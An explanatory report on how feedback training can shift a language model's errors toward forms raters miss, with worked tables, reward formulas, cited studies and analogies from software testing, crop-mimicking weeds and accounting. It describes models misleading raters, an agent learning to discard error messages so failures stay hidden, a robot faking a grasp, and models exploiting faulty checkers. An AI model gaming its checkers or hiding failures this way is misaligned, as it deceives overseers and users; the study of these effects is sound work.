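# How feedback training shifts model errors to forms that raters miss

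## Feedback training and the errors raters miss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that are easier to recognise than to write down, such as a helpful answer or a clear summary. It did much to turn text predictors into assistants like ChatGPT, released in 2022, and it remains a standard stage in building them.

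The people who judge a model's outputs, here called raters, overlook some mistakes, and feedback training directly discourages only the mistakes they mark down. A trained model may therefore make far fewer of the errors that raters notice but just as many of the errors they miss, or even more. The remaining errors are then harder to find than the ones training removed, and the error rate that developers measure falls faster than the real one. How often this happens, and how badly, is disputed.

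### The training loop

RLHF in its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the idea to the company's general-purpose language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The feedback loop then followed in four steps.

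The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater ranks them from best to worst. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this method used the raters' time efficiently.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The fitting rests on an assumption about how scores relate to choices:

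P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, the network predicts that raters will pick each one half the time. If A scores one point higher, it predicts that they will pick A about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step and no human labels; the reward model scored the answers. They also subtracted a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a model optimized too hard for the score exploits quirks of the reward model. The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is right.

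Developers can repeat the loop with fresh comparisons, and they now combine it with other kinds of training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one stage among several. A newer stage rewards the model for passing an automatic check, for instance on the final answer to a mathematics problem. Language models, called AI judges in this role, now make many of the comparisons that people once made. This report uses "checker" for anything that accepts or rejects an output, whether a rater, a test suite, a reward model or an AI judge.

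### Correct, approved, rewarded

None of those four steps directly checks whether the output is correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the output is correct, as experts with unlimited time would determine. The second is whether a rater approves it, usually under time pressure. The third is the score the output receives in training, which is an automatic stand-in for approval.

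Raters can prefer an incorrect answer for innocent reasons. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer in a comparison was only preferred to the alternatives, and that every answer shown may be wrong. Raters' choices also depend on their instructions. When helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritize helpfulness for the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Pairs of their training raters agreed on 72.6 percent of comparisons.

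The reward model then adds errors of its own. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the raters they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and the choices of other raters with 69.6 percent. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how far scores can diverge from quality, using preference data with deliberately corrupted labels. In an intentionally extreme case, with half of the preferences corrupted, picking the answers that the reward model scored highest worked no better than picking at random, yet the scores kept rising. In a less artificial experiment from the same paper, the experimenter secretly swapped people's recorded preferences, and 91 percent of the swaps went unnoticed.

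Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 percent chance that a rater answers at random. Random mistakes affect good and bad answers alike, so they average out over thousands of comparisons, but blind spots that raters share do not. Suppose two answers differ only in one date, and raters never look dates up. They will split about evenly, and by the formula above the fitted reward will give the two answers the same score, however many comparisons the developers collect. If the answer with the wrong date also sounds more confident and wins 60 percent of the time, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.4 points higher than the correct one.

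### Conspicuous and subtle errors

An error is conspicuous if a given checker usually catches it and subtle if the checker usually misses it.

Suppose a model is asked for a Python function that returns the median of a list. A program with a misspelt variable name crashes on the first run, and any rater who runs it will reject it. A program that sorts the list into `s` and returns `s[len(s)//2]` is also wrong, but it works on every list of odd length. A rater who tests it on 3, 1, 2 gets the right answer, 2, but on 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3 instead of 2.5.

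Most readers would notice at once if a factual answer said that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Literature, but they would probably miss the error in a statement that she won the physics prize in 1903 and the chemistry prize in 1910. She won the chemistry prize in 1911. The rest of the statement is true and the tone is right, so to find the mistake a rater has to look up a date they have no obvious reason to doubt.

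A proof that the square root of 12 is irrational is obviously wrong if it starts by calling 12 a prime number. The error is harder to see in a proof that assumes the root equals p/q in lowest terms, derives p² = 12q², and concludes that 12 divides p because it divides p². The same step is valid in the familiar proof for the square root of 2, but it fails for 12, which divides 36 but not 6. The square root of 12 is still irrational, so a checker who looks only at the conclusion will find nothing wrong.

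Whether an error is subtle or conspicuous depends on who checks it and how. A rater who happens to try a list of four numbers catches the median bug immediately, and a historian of science might well catch the Curie date. More time or a better tool can also make a subtle error conspicuous.

### Four rates from one table

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 outputs, and a panel of experts later establishes which of them were really correct. The numbers are made up.

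| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Output is wrong | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The true error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong by the best available standard, which is 200 in 1,000, or 20 percent. The measured error rate is the share that the checker marks as wrong, which is 180 in 1,000, or 18 percent. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches, which is 150 of 200, or 75 percent. The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker approves, which is 50 of 200, or 25 percent. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate. They also report an evaluation error rate, the share of all verdicts that are mistaken in either direction, which is 8 percent in the table.

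The measured error rate, 18 percent, is misleadingly close to the true rate of 20 percent. The rater missed a quarter of the wrong outputs, 50 in all, but also rejected 30 good ones, which offset most of those misses. To judge how far to trust an approved answer, a user needs the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, not the false approval rate. Here that share is 50 of 820, or about 6 percent, and it depends on how many wrong outputs the model produced.

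Most published error rates for language models count the errors that were detected. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had contractors mark made-up facts in tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain nothing beyond the supplied text. The contractors, who came from the team that supplied the training data, found a rate of 41 percent for GPT-3 and 21 percent for InstructGPT. Much of that improvement is surely real, since a rater can compare a summary with its source. But the two percentages alone can't show how much of the drop came from the model inventing less and how much from the contractors missing more of its inventions.

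### Residue and migration

This section examines the claim that feedback training makes a model's errors harder for raters to catch. The claim has two versions, which a rater could not tell apart while rating.

In the first version, training removes the conspicuous errors and leaves the subtle ones. For example, the model stops writing programs that crash, but it writes median functions that fail on even-length lists as often as before. Subtle errors then make up a larger share of the total only because the other errors are gone. This is called *residue*. The rater's detection rate falls even though the rater is no worse at finding errors and the model has improved. The number of subtle errors might even fall, if what a model learns from visible mistakes carries over to hidden ones, while their share of the total still grows.

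In the second version, called *migration*, the number of subtle errors rises because training rewarded outputs that contain them. Suppose a model cannot solve a programming problem. Before training, its failed attempts crash. Afterwards, they run and handle the two or three simple inputs that a rater is likely to try, but fail on the others. Or suppose a model used to describe a date as uncertain. If raters prefer a definite date and do not check it, training will favour giving one, whether or not it is right.

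Under pure residue, the model has improved, but by less than the measured error rate suggests. Under migration, the true error rate can stay the same or rise while the measured rate falls, and more training of the same kind may make the problem worse. The calculations for both cases start from the table above.

Both explanations predict a fall in the detection rate, so observing one doesn't distinguish between them. Telling them apart requires counting subtle errors before and after training, using a stricter standard than the checker that guided the training. The count before training is needed because models make many hard-to-detect errors without any feedback training, so an error being hard to detect is not by itself evidence that RLHF produced it. Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF and found that false approval rates rose by 18 to 24 percentage points.

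Neither version requires a model that intends to deceive anyone. The last step of the loop makes high-scoring outputs more probable, whatever the reason for the high score. If an answer with a wrong date scores as well as one with the right date, training does not favor the right one. This can happen without any part of the model representing the rater or the rater's habits. Wen and colleagues call the effect "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. A model that did represent its raters' blind spots and exploited them would also shift its errors to forms that raters miss, so counting errors cannot show whether a model intends to deceive.

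### The hand in front of the camera

This concern dates from the beginning of feedback training. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a company post that accompanied the research, describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects while human evaluators watched on video. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved.

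This looks like a shift toward errors that raters miss. Agents in that project began by moving at random, so a steady habit of blocking the view must have come from the training. But the evidence is anecdotal, with no count of how often agents blocked the view or how many evaluators were misled.

In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the reward closely followed what people could see. They gave raters clips of one or two seconds and told them to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." The standard versions of their robot tasks penalise large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints), but they removed that penalty because torques are not directly visible to a human supervisor.

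They also ran into a failure with a different cause. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons as the agent changed, since a person watching an endless rally can see that something is wrong. More comparisons would not have helped with the robot hand, because the hand fooled the people making them. OpenAI solved that problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators judge depth.

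## Why an imperfect checker changes the mix of errors

A rater's detection rate varies with the type of error. The same person may catch nine out of ten programs that crash but only one in five that fail on even-length lists, so their overall rate depends on the mix of errors the model makes, which training changes.

Let e_i be the share of all outputs that contain an error of type i, and d_i the share of those errors that the checker catches. Assume that each wrong output contains one type of error and, for now, that the checker never rejects a correct output. Then, with Σ meaning a sum over all types of error:

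true error rate = Σ e_i

measured error rate = Σ e_i d_i

share of approved outputs that are wrong = Σ e_i(1 − d_i) / (1 − Σ e_i d_i)

The last formula divides the wrong outputs that pass the checker by all the outputs that pass it. The overall detection rate is the measured rate divided by the true rate, which makes it an average of the d_i, weighted by how common each type of error is.

In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) prove a version of the last formula that needs no breakdown by type and still holds when the checker rejects some correct outputs. It multiplies the true error rate by the share of errors missed, then divides by the share of outputs approved. For the rater in the earlier table, this gives 0.20 × 0.25 / 0.82, the same 6 percent as before.

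### One falling detection rate, three explanations

Suppose a rater judges 1,000 outputs and catches 90 percent of conspicuous errors but only 20 percent of subtle ones. Before training, the model makes 200 conspicuous errors and 100 subtle ones. The rater catches 180 conspicuous errors and 20 subtle ones, so the measured error rate is 20 percent, but the true rate is 30 percent. Of the 800 outputs the rater approves, 100 are wrong.

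Feedback training then removes nine tenths of the conspicuous errors. The table shows three things that could meanwhile happen to the subtle ones.

| | Conspicuous errors | Subtle errors | True error rate | Measured error rate | Detection rate | Approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 200 | 100 | 30% | 20% | 67% | 12.5% |
| Residue | 20 | 100 | 12% | 3.8% | 32% | 8.5% |
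| Partial migration | 20 | 180 | 20% | 5.4% | 27% | 15.4% |
| Full migration | 20 | 280 | 30% | 7.4% | 25% | 24.4% |

Under residue, the measured error rate falls to about a fifth of what it was and the true rate falls only to two fifths, but approved outputs are wrong less often. Under full migration, a subtle error replaces every conspicuous error that training removes. The model is wrong as often as before, but the measured rate drops by almost two thirds, and an approved output is about twice as likely to be wrong as it was before training.

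The detection rate falls in all three cases, to 32, 27 and 25 percent, so we can't distinguish them by the fall alone. The number of wrong outputs that the rater approves is more informative, because it falls from 100 to 82 under residue but rises to 146 and 226 under the two degrees of migration. If the rater's skill at catching each type of error stays the same, that number can rise only when some type of error has become more common. A second checker can help count the wrong outputs that the rater approves, but only to the extent that it catches what the rater misses.

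### How training reweights outputs

Whether subtle errors stay put or multiply depends on the last step of the training loop, where the algorithm raises the reward but pays a penalty for leaving the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write the goal as

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the new model's outputs of ln(new probability / starting probability). The number β sets how heavily training penalizes distance from the starting model. With no penalty, the best strategy would be to always produce the highest-scoring output.

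Imagine that a developer could set the probability of every possible output directly. At the best setting, moving a sliver of probability from one output to another gains nothing. This means that the quantity r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every output y, where r(y) is the reward, π₀(y) the starting probability and π(y) the new one. Solving for the new probability gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

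where Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. So training multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards from automatic checks, and notes that the algorithms in actual use only approximate the goal behind it.

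In the example, let the reward be the probability that the rater approves, which is 1 for a correct output, 0.8 for a subtle error and 0.1 for a conspicuous error. With an illustrative β of 0.25, the multipliers are about 55 for correct outputs, 25 for subtle errors and 1.5 for conspicuous ones. The ratio of subtle to conspicuous errors grows by a factor of exp(0.7/0.25), or about 16. This factor is the same on every task because the ratio does not involve correct outputs.

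### Tasks with no correct answer within reach

On the starting mix above, where 70 percent of outputs are correct, the new shares are about 93 percent correct, 6 percent subtle errors and under 1 percent conspicuous errors. The ratio has changed 16-fold, but this isn't migration, because subtle errors have fallen from 10 percent to 6. Although the rater catches only one in five of them, that is enough to give correct answers an advantage, which the exponential magnifies. The outcome is better than the one in the residue row of the table, since both kinds of error have become rarer.

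The model may be unable to solve some tasks at all, perhaps because it lacks the skill or a piece of information. If its errors have the same two-to-one ratio as before, two thirds of its outputs on these tasks are conspicuously wrong and one third are subtly wrong. After training, about 89 percent are subtly wrong. The measured error rate drops from 67 percent to 28 percent, even though every output is still wrong. The model's inability to solve the tasks is central to a dispute over one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which the model received only part of each story it had to answer questions about.

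The rater's detection rate falls from 67 to 28 percent on both kinds of task. The number of subtle errors went down on one and nearly tripled on the other, but the fall in detection is the same because it depends only on the ratio of subtle to conspicuous errors.

Most real tasks lie somewhere in between. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the exact condition under which training makes an unwanted behaviour more common. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the condition applies to any trait that an output either has or lacks. A trait becomes more common if the average of exp(reward/β) is larger over the starting model's outputs that have the trait than over those that don't. In the running example, subtle errors have a multiplier of about 25. They become more common if fewer than about 34 percent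 of the starting model's answers are correct, because the average over all other outputs is then below 25.

That threshold depends on how hard the developer optimises. When training is very gentle (a large β), the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, and the threshold in the example rises to 70 percent. On tasks where half of the model's answers are correct, subtle errors start at 16.7 percent of outputs, rise to 17.7 percent when β is 1, and fall to 12.8 percent when β is 0.25. So a developer might see more subtle errors early on and fewer later. Shapira and colleagues warn that the effect can also reverse in the opposite direction, because a few rare outputs with very high rewards count for more as optimisation gets stronger.

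The effect doesn't require training, either. Developers sometimes draw several answers from a model and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose the scores match the approval rates above and the developer draws four answers to each task. Subtle errors then fall from 10 percent to below 1 percent on the starting mix, but they rise from 33 percent to 80 percent where no answer is correct.

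Under the formula, an output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Rate or Fate?* that training on automatic checks can't teach a model to solve a problem for which it never produces a correct answer. They assume that the checker approves every kind of wrong answer equally often, so training on such a problem doesn't favour any wrong answer over another. If the checker misses some errors more often than others, training can still shift the mix of wrong answers, even though accuracy can't improve.

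These numbers treat each task separately, but a real model uses the same network for every task and may carry habits from one to another. A model that learns to write plausible-looking code for problems it can't solve might do the same on problems it can, or it might apply careful habits learned on easy problems to hard ones. The formula can't predict which will happen.

### Correct answers that look worse

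Subtle errors can also become more common on tasks the model can solve, if raters approve them more often than correct answers. Raters might reject a correct answer because it admits uncertainty, contradicts something they believe, or comes in an unexpected format.

Suppose the rater approves only 70 percent of correct answers but still approves 80 percent of subtle errors. With the same starting mix and β again at 0.25, training leaves about 21 conspicuous errors and 172 subtle ones per 1,000 outputs, close to the counts in the partial migration row. Correct answers also rise from 70 to 81 percent, because both they and subtle errors replace conspicuous errors. Lowering β to 0.1 raises subtle errors to 28 percent and reduces correct answers to 72 percent.

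Over those two steps, the rater's approval rate rises from 59 percent to 70 and then to 73. More optimisation has raised approval while undoing most of the gain in accuracy. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Small preferences are enough to start this shift. In the earlier example, the confident wrong date had a 0.4-point advantage, which multiplies its odds about fivefold at a β of 0.25.

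Rad and colleagues define J as the share of correct answers that the checker approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. In their analysis, wrong answers disappear if J is positive and replace correct ones if it is negative. They tested this by training a small language model to write Python while randomly corrupting the automatic tests' verdicts. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

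Their result is reassuring about checkers that merely make many mistakes, because even a poor checker usually approves correct answers more often than wrong ones. But J uses a single approval rate for all wrong answers. In the example with the 70 percent approval rate, the rater at first approves only a third of wrong answers, so J is 0.37. Subtle errors still increase, and by the end of training at β = 0.25 they make up such a large share of wrong answers that the rater approves 72 percent of all wrong answers and J falls just below zero. Rad and colleagues point out that the two approval rates can drift during training, so a J calculated beforehand describes only the direction in which training starts.

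In mathematics, checkers often reject correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) attributes this to rigid matching rules, which can mark a valid answer wrong because of how the model wrote it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5 percent were correct.

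False rejections don't cause migration unless the checker also prefers some wrong answers, and many strict checkers do not. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct mathematics answers but approved no wrong ones. An AI judge rejected 16.2 percent of the correct answers and approved 33.6 percent of the wrong ones. Both checkers approved correct answers more often than wrong ones, although the judge's average could hide a kind of error that it approves almost every time.

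### Which blind spots training finds

In the calculations above, the checker's mistakes follow a pattern. Random mistakes affect training differently because they give every wrong answer the same chance of approval, so training doesn't favor one wrong answer over another. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports training runs with random errors added to the results of automatic tests. With 5 percent of correct programs rejected, raising the share of wrong programs approved from 5 to 50 percent lowered the best test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. Each setting was run only once, so small differences between the scores mean little.

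Patterned mistakes can do far more damage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately gave the checker various faults. One faulty checker approved any answer close enough to the right one. Its false approval rate climbed to nearly 1 within about 50 training steps, and the model's accuracy levelled off below what it reached with a perfect checker. After that point almost every answer received full reward, so training no longer favoured exact answers over near misses.

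The rise in the false approval rate shows that nearly all the remaining errors were near misses. It doesn't establish migration, in which near misses become more common than before training, because the same rise would occur if the model had only stopped making large mistakes. The plateau is better evidence of harm because it comes from comparing the model with one that learned from a perfect checker.

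Other faults did more harm. When the checker approved anything containing the word "python", the model began writing imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to near zero. Approving anything containing "Certainly" did less harm, because the model could open with that word and still do the sum correctly. The "python" checker had rarely approved a wrong answer at the start, so its initial error rate would not have predicted the collapse.

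Faulty rejections, by contrast, often did little harm because the models learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in one particular format, the model stopped using that format and, after some delay, became about as accurate as with a perfect checker.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and repeat the outputs that fool it. They also report a study in which errors did not migrate to forms the checker misses. Its automatic tests for a set of programming problems approved some wrong programs, which inflated the training score, but the share of such programs didn't grow over 800 training steps, and accuracy on separate problems was unaffected. It is uncertain how far these results apply to human raters, because all of them concern automatic checkers, and 44 of the 46 surveyed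 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also miss an error because they never see the evidence. When an AI agent installs software or searches the web, the rater may see only a short log or a final message. If the error doesn't appear there, more time or expertise won't help the rater find it.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models feedback training when the rater sees only part of what happened. The rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever attempt seems better given that belief. The developer trains the reward model as though the rater had seen everything. Given enough comparisons, the reward model learns to predict how good an attempt looks to the rater, and training then favours attempts that look good.

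Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to an ideal agent that does what the rater wants. *Deceptive inflation* occurs when raters overestimate the agent's work by more, on average, than they would overestimate the ideal agent's, and the agent also looks better to them than the ideal one. In their example, an agent has to install graphics software and can add a command that discards error messages. If the installation fails without that command, the rater sees an error in the log. If it fails with the command, the log shows nothing, and the rater has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. A rater who isn't suspicious enough will prefer the log without the error, so training teaches the agent to discard the messages.

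*Overjustification* occurs when the agent does worse work in order to make raters underestimate it less. In a second example, the agent has to install a software library, and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. The agent can prove that it succeeded by switching on detailed logging, but the rater would rather not read the long output. If the rater doubts that an empty log means success, training favours the detailed log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, which keeps the advisor well informed but leaves no time to plan what comes next.

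The second example also shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the rater's assumptions. When Lang and colleagues simulated a rater who was 90 percent sure that an empty log meant success, the trained agent skipped the installation, since doing nothing also left the log empty. With a rater who was only 10 percent sure, the agent chose the detailed log. Neither agent took the best action, which was to install the library quietly.

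Their central theorem states that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the agent that looks best to the rater isn't truly best, and the truly best agent isn't the one that looks best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. The reasoning is short. Let J be the true average value of an agent's work and J_obs its average value as it appears to the rater. The gap between them is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

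J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The trained agent has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the ideal agent, so J_obs − J is larger. Since this difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, the trained agent must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. If E⁺ is higher, raters overestimate the agent more and its work looks better to them, which is deceptive inflation. If E⁻ is lower, raters underestimate the agent less but its work is worse, which is overjustification.

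When each output is either right or wrong and the rater either accepts or rejects it, E⁺ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and E⁻ is the share that are right but rejected. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), a follow-up, calls J_obs − J the evaluation error. In the four-row table, this is the true error rate minus the measured one. It is 10 percentage points before training, 8.2 under residue, 14.6 under partial migration, and 22.6 under full migration.

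The theorem shows that when raters see only part of the work, and the behavior that looks best to them is not the best behavior, more comparisons of the same kind won't fix the problem. It does not prove that migration occurs, because migration compares a model with its own state before training, while Lang and colleagues compare the trained agent with an ideal one. An agent could make fewer hidden errors than it did before training and still count as deceptively inflating its performance, because the ideal agent would make fewer still. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the failure.

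Lang and colleagues tried to correct for the rater's limited view by building the rater's beliefs into the training. In three of four simulated cases, the agent then made the best choice, which it had not done under ordinary training. The correction requires knowing exactly what the rater believes after each observation, which nobody knows for real people. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) explores whether a model of human beliefs could instead just be broad enough to include the true ones. Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs can leave some of the rater's preferences unknown. In the graphics software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard error messages, so the rater's choices can't be used to learn how much the rater would mind that setting.

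## The same effect in software testing, weeds and accounting

Software testers described a version of this effect decades before anyone trained a language model on human feedback. Beizer (1990) wrote in *Software Testing Techniques* that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs against which those methods are ineffectual," which he called the pesticide paradox. Farmers and financial regulators face a similar problem, but unlike bugs, weeds and company managers can adapt to the methods used against them.

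### Bugs that testing leaves behind

Suppose a team runs the same 500 tests before every release. At first the tests find many bugs, which the programmers fix. After a few releases the tests find almost none. The remaining bugs are a residue that none of the 500 tests can trigger, and most of them were in the program from the start.

A bug is a piece of faulty code that stays the same however often someone tests it, though popular accounts of the pesticide paradox often suggest otherwise. QATestLab's *What is the pesticide paradox?*, a page from a testing company, compares bugs to insects that develop resistance and "form immunity to existing test cases." *Is there a Pesticide paradox in testing?* (2011), a tester's blog post, objects to the name because repeating a test doesn't create more bugs. In farming, the paradox is that spraying can make a pest more abundant by upsetting the balance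 between the pest and its predators. The post treats Beizer's law as a sensible warning against relying on a single method.

The objection is right about the bugs, but Beizer says the programmers adapt. By his account, test suites wear out because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits to avoid them, and better feedback wears the tests out faster. The result is still residue if the programmers just stop making the mistakes that the tests catch. It would be migration if they began writing code that passed the tests but worked less well, as someone paid a bonus for passing tests might. Beizer, though, describes programmers who are trying to write better software.

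With his second law, the complexity barrier, he answers readers who find the first reassuring because the software at least keeps improving. He argues that software grows more complex until it reaches the limit of what people can manage, and that its bugs grow more complex with it. A team that has removed the easy bugs can build something more ambitious, so subtle bugs may become more numerous from one release to the next even though testing never favoured them. Anyone comparing the counts could mistake the increase for migration. A comparison of two language models has the same problem if people give the newer one harder tasks.

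### Weeds that look like the crop

A farmer who weeds by hand pulls up the plants that look least like the crop. The weeds that escape produce seed, and their offspring inherit the appearance that saved them. Biologists call the outcome Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov. *Vavilovian Mimicry* (McElroy, 2014) describes three roles: the crop is the model, the weed is the mimic, and the "operator" is the person, animal or machine that tells them apart.

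Vavilov concluded that rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Early farmers spared the rye plants that resembled their crops, and harvesting favoured plants that held on to their grain. Rye eventually became a crop in places that were too cold for wheat or had soil too poor for it. The farming practices that shaped rye are lost, so McElroy turns to living weeds for better evidence.

The best-studied of them is barnyard grass, a serious weed of rice. Its common form sprawls along the ground and often has red stems. A second form grows upright with green stems, and its seedlings are hard to tell from rice. *Genomic evidence of human selection on Vavilovian mimicry* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two forms from China's Yangtze River basin. The study sequenced the genomes of 328 samples, according to Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence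 on crop mimicry* (2019), and found less genetic diversity among the mimics. Lower diversity is expected if only a small part of the original population survived to breed.

Ye and colleagues estimate that the mimics evolved from the ordinary form as recently as 1,000 years ago. They also found signs of selection in regions of the genome containing 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape. One of these genes, *LAZY1*, helps control the angle at which side shoots grow.

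This is migration, since a form that farmers could hardly detect became common where it had been rare or absent. The genomes can't show what caused the selection, however, and upright growth might help a weed in a crowded paddy for reasons unrelated to weeding. Kenneth Olsen, a co-author of the study, gives some further evidence in Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*. Common barnyard grass is a major weed in the United States, but the mimic never became widespread in the main rice region, the southern Mississippi valley. He speculates that American farmers use machines instead of weeding by hand, so a weed gains little by looking like rice. The explanation fits, but the two regions differ in many other ways.

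### Moths that evolved on a screen

Bond and Kamil (2002), in *Visual Predators Select for Crypticity and Polymorphism in Virtual Prey*, recreated this kind of selection in a laboratory. Four blue jays searched for moths, shown as grey triangles about 6 millimetres high, on a computer screen with a speckled background. Half of the displays contained one moth, and the rest had none. A jay that pecked a moth got a food pellet.

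Each moth's wing pattern came from a string of computer code that served as its chromosome. At the end of each day, a program chose parents from the population of 200, combined their code and added random mutations to produce 200 new moths for the next day. A moth that the jays had overlooked was 2.5 times as likely to become a parent as the average moth they had found. Among the found moths, those that took longest to find had an advantage of up to 25 percent. Bond and Kamil ran this three times from the same starting population, for 100 generations each time.

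They measured camouflage with an index that compared the range of greys in a moth with the range in the background. The index rose from 0.47 in the first generation to an average of 0.60 in the last five. It also drifted upward in 200 control populations whose parents the program picked at random, but all three populations hunted by jays ended significantly higher. The jays were right on 92 percent of trials with the least camouflaged moths and 76 percent with the most camouflaged.

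Even so, the jays' average accuracy barely changed over the 100 generations. They found well-camouflaged moths more reliably when most of the others were well camouflaged too, apparently because they searched more carefully. They also improved from one run of the experiment to the next. So migration can occur without a fall in the detection rate. The earlier calculations held the rater's skill constant, but real raters may become more careful as errors get harder to find. A steady detection rate would then hide the change in the errors.

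A second set of 200 controls replaced the birds with a formula. Bond and Kamil worked out how well the jays had detected moths at each level of camouflage, and used that relationship to decide which moths bred. Unlike a real jay, the formula took no account of how common a wing pattern was. Camouflage rose even further than it had with the jays. Real jays tend to look for the features of moths they have recently found, so they often miss unusual ones. This let a variety of patterns survive, and the measure of variety rose from 0.27 to 0.53. The birds' flexibility slowed the rise in camouflage, but partly because they overlooked some fairly conspicuous moths.

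In an earlier experiment that Bond and Kamil recount, the moths came in a few fixed types. One new type was so hard to see that the jays seldom found it, and it drove all the others to extinction.

In these experiments, the program always refilled the population with more moths for the jays to hunt. In feedback training, a language model can replace a detected error with a correct answer, so the closest parallel to the experiments is training on a task that the model can't solve.

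### Managers who changed their methods

After accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 to curb fraud and misleading accounts. Managers can raise reported profit in two broad ways. They can choose favourable accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. These estimates affect accruals, the part of profit that doesn't correspond to cash received or spent in the year. Or managers can change the business itself by cutting research and advertising, offering discounts to bring sales forward, or making more goods than they need so that each one bears a smaller share of fixed costs. Accountants call the second approach real earnings management. It can cost shareholders more, but it is harder to detect because a company that cuts its advertising has really spent less, and its accounts correctly report that.

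In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, a 2007 working paper published in *The Accounting Review* in 2008, Cohen, Dey and Lys examined whether firms moved from accrual-based to real earnings management. They used 87,217 annual records from 8,157 non-financial firms between 1987 and 2005. Because they couldn't observe manipulation directly in these data, they predicted each firm's normal accruals from its revenue growth and its property and equipment, using other firms in the same industry and year. They treated the difference between actual and predicted accruals as discretionary, and ignored whether it was positive or negative because an accrual that raises profit in one year usually lowers it in the next.

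The size of discretionary accruals grew by about 0.3 percent of a firm's assets each year. It was 2.7 percentage points above that trend in 2000 and 2001, the years of the major scandals, and 1.5 points below it from 2002 onward.

To measure real earnings management, they predicted normal production costs, discretionary spending and operating cash flow from each firm's sales. After the Act, production costs were 3.2 points above trend and discretionary spending was 1.1 points below, which is what overproduction and spending cuts would cause. Cash flow rose slightly, but this is hard to interpret because discounts reduce cash flow while spending cuts increase it.

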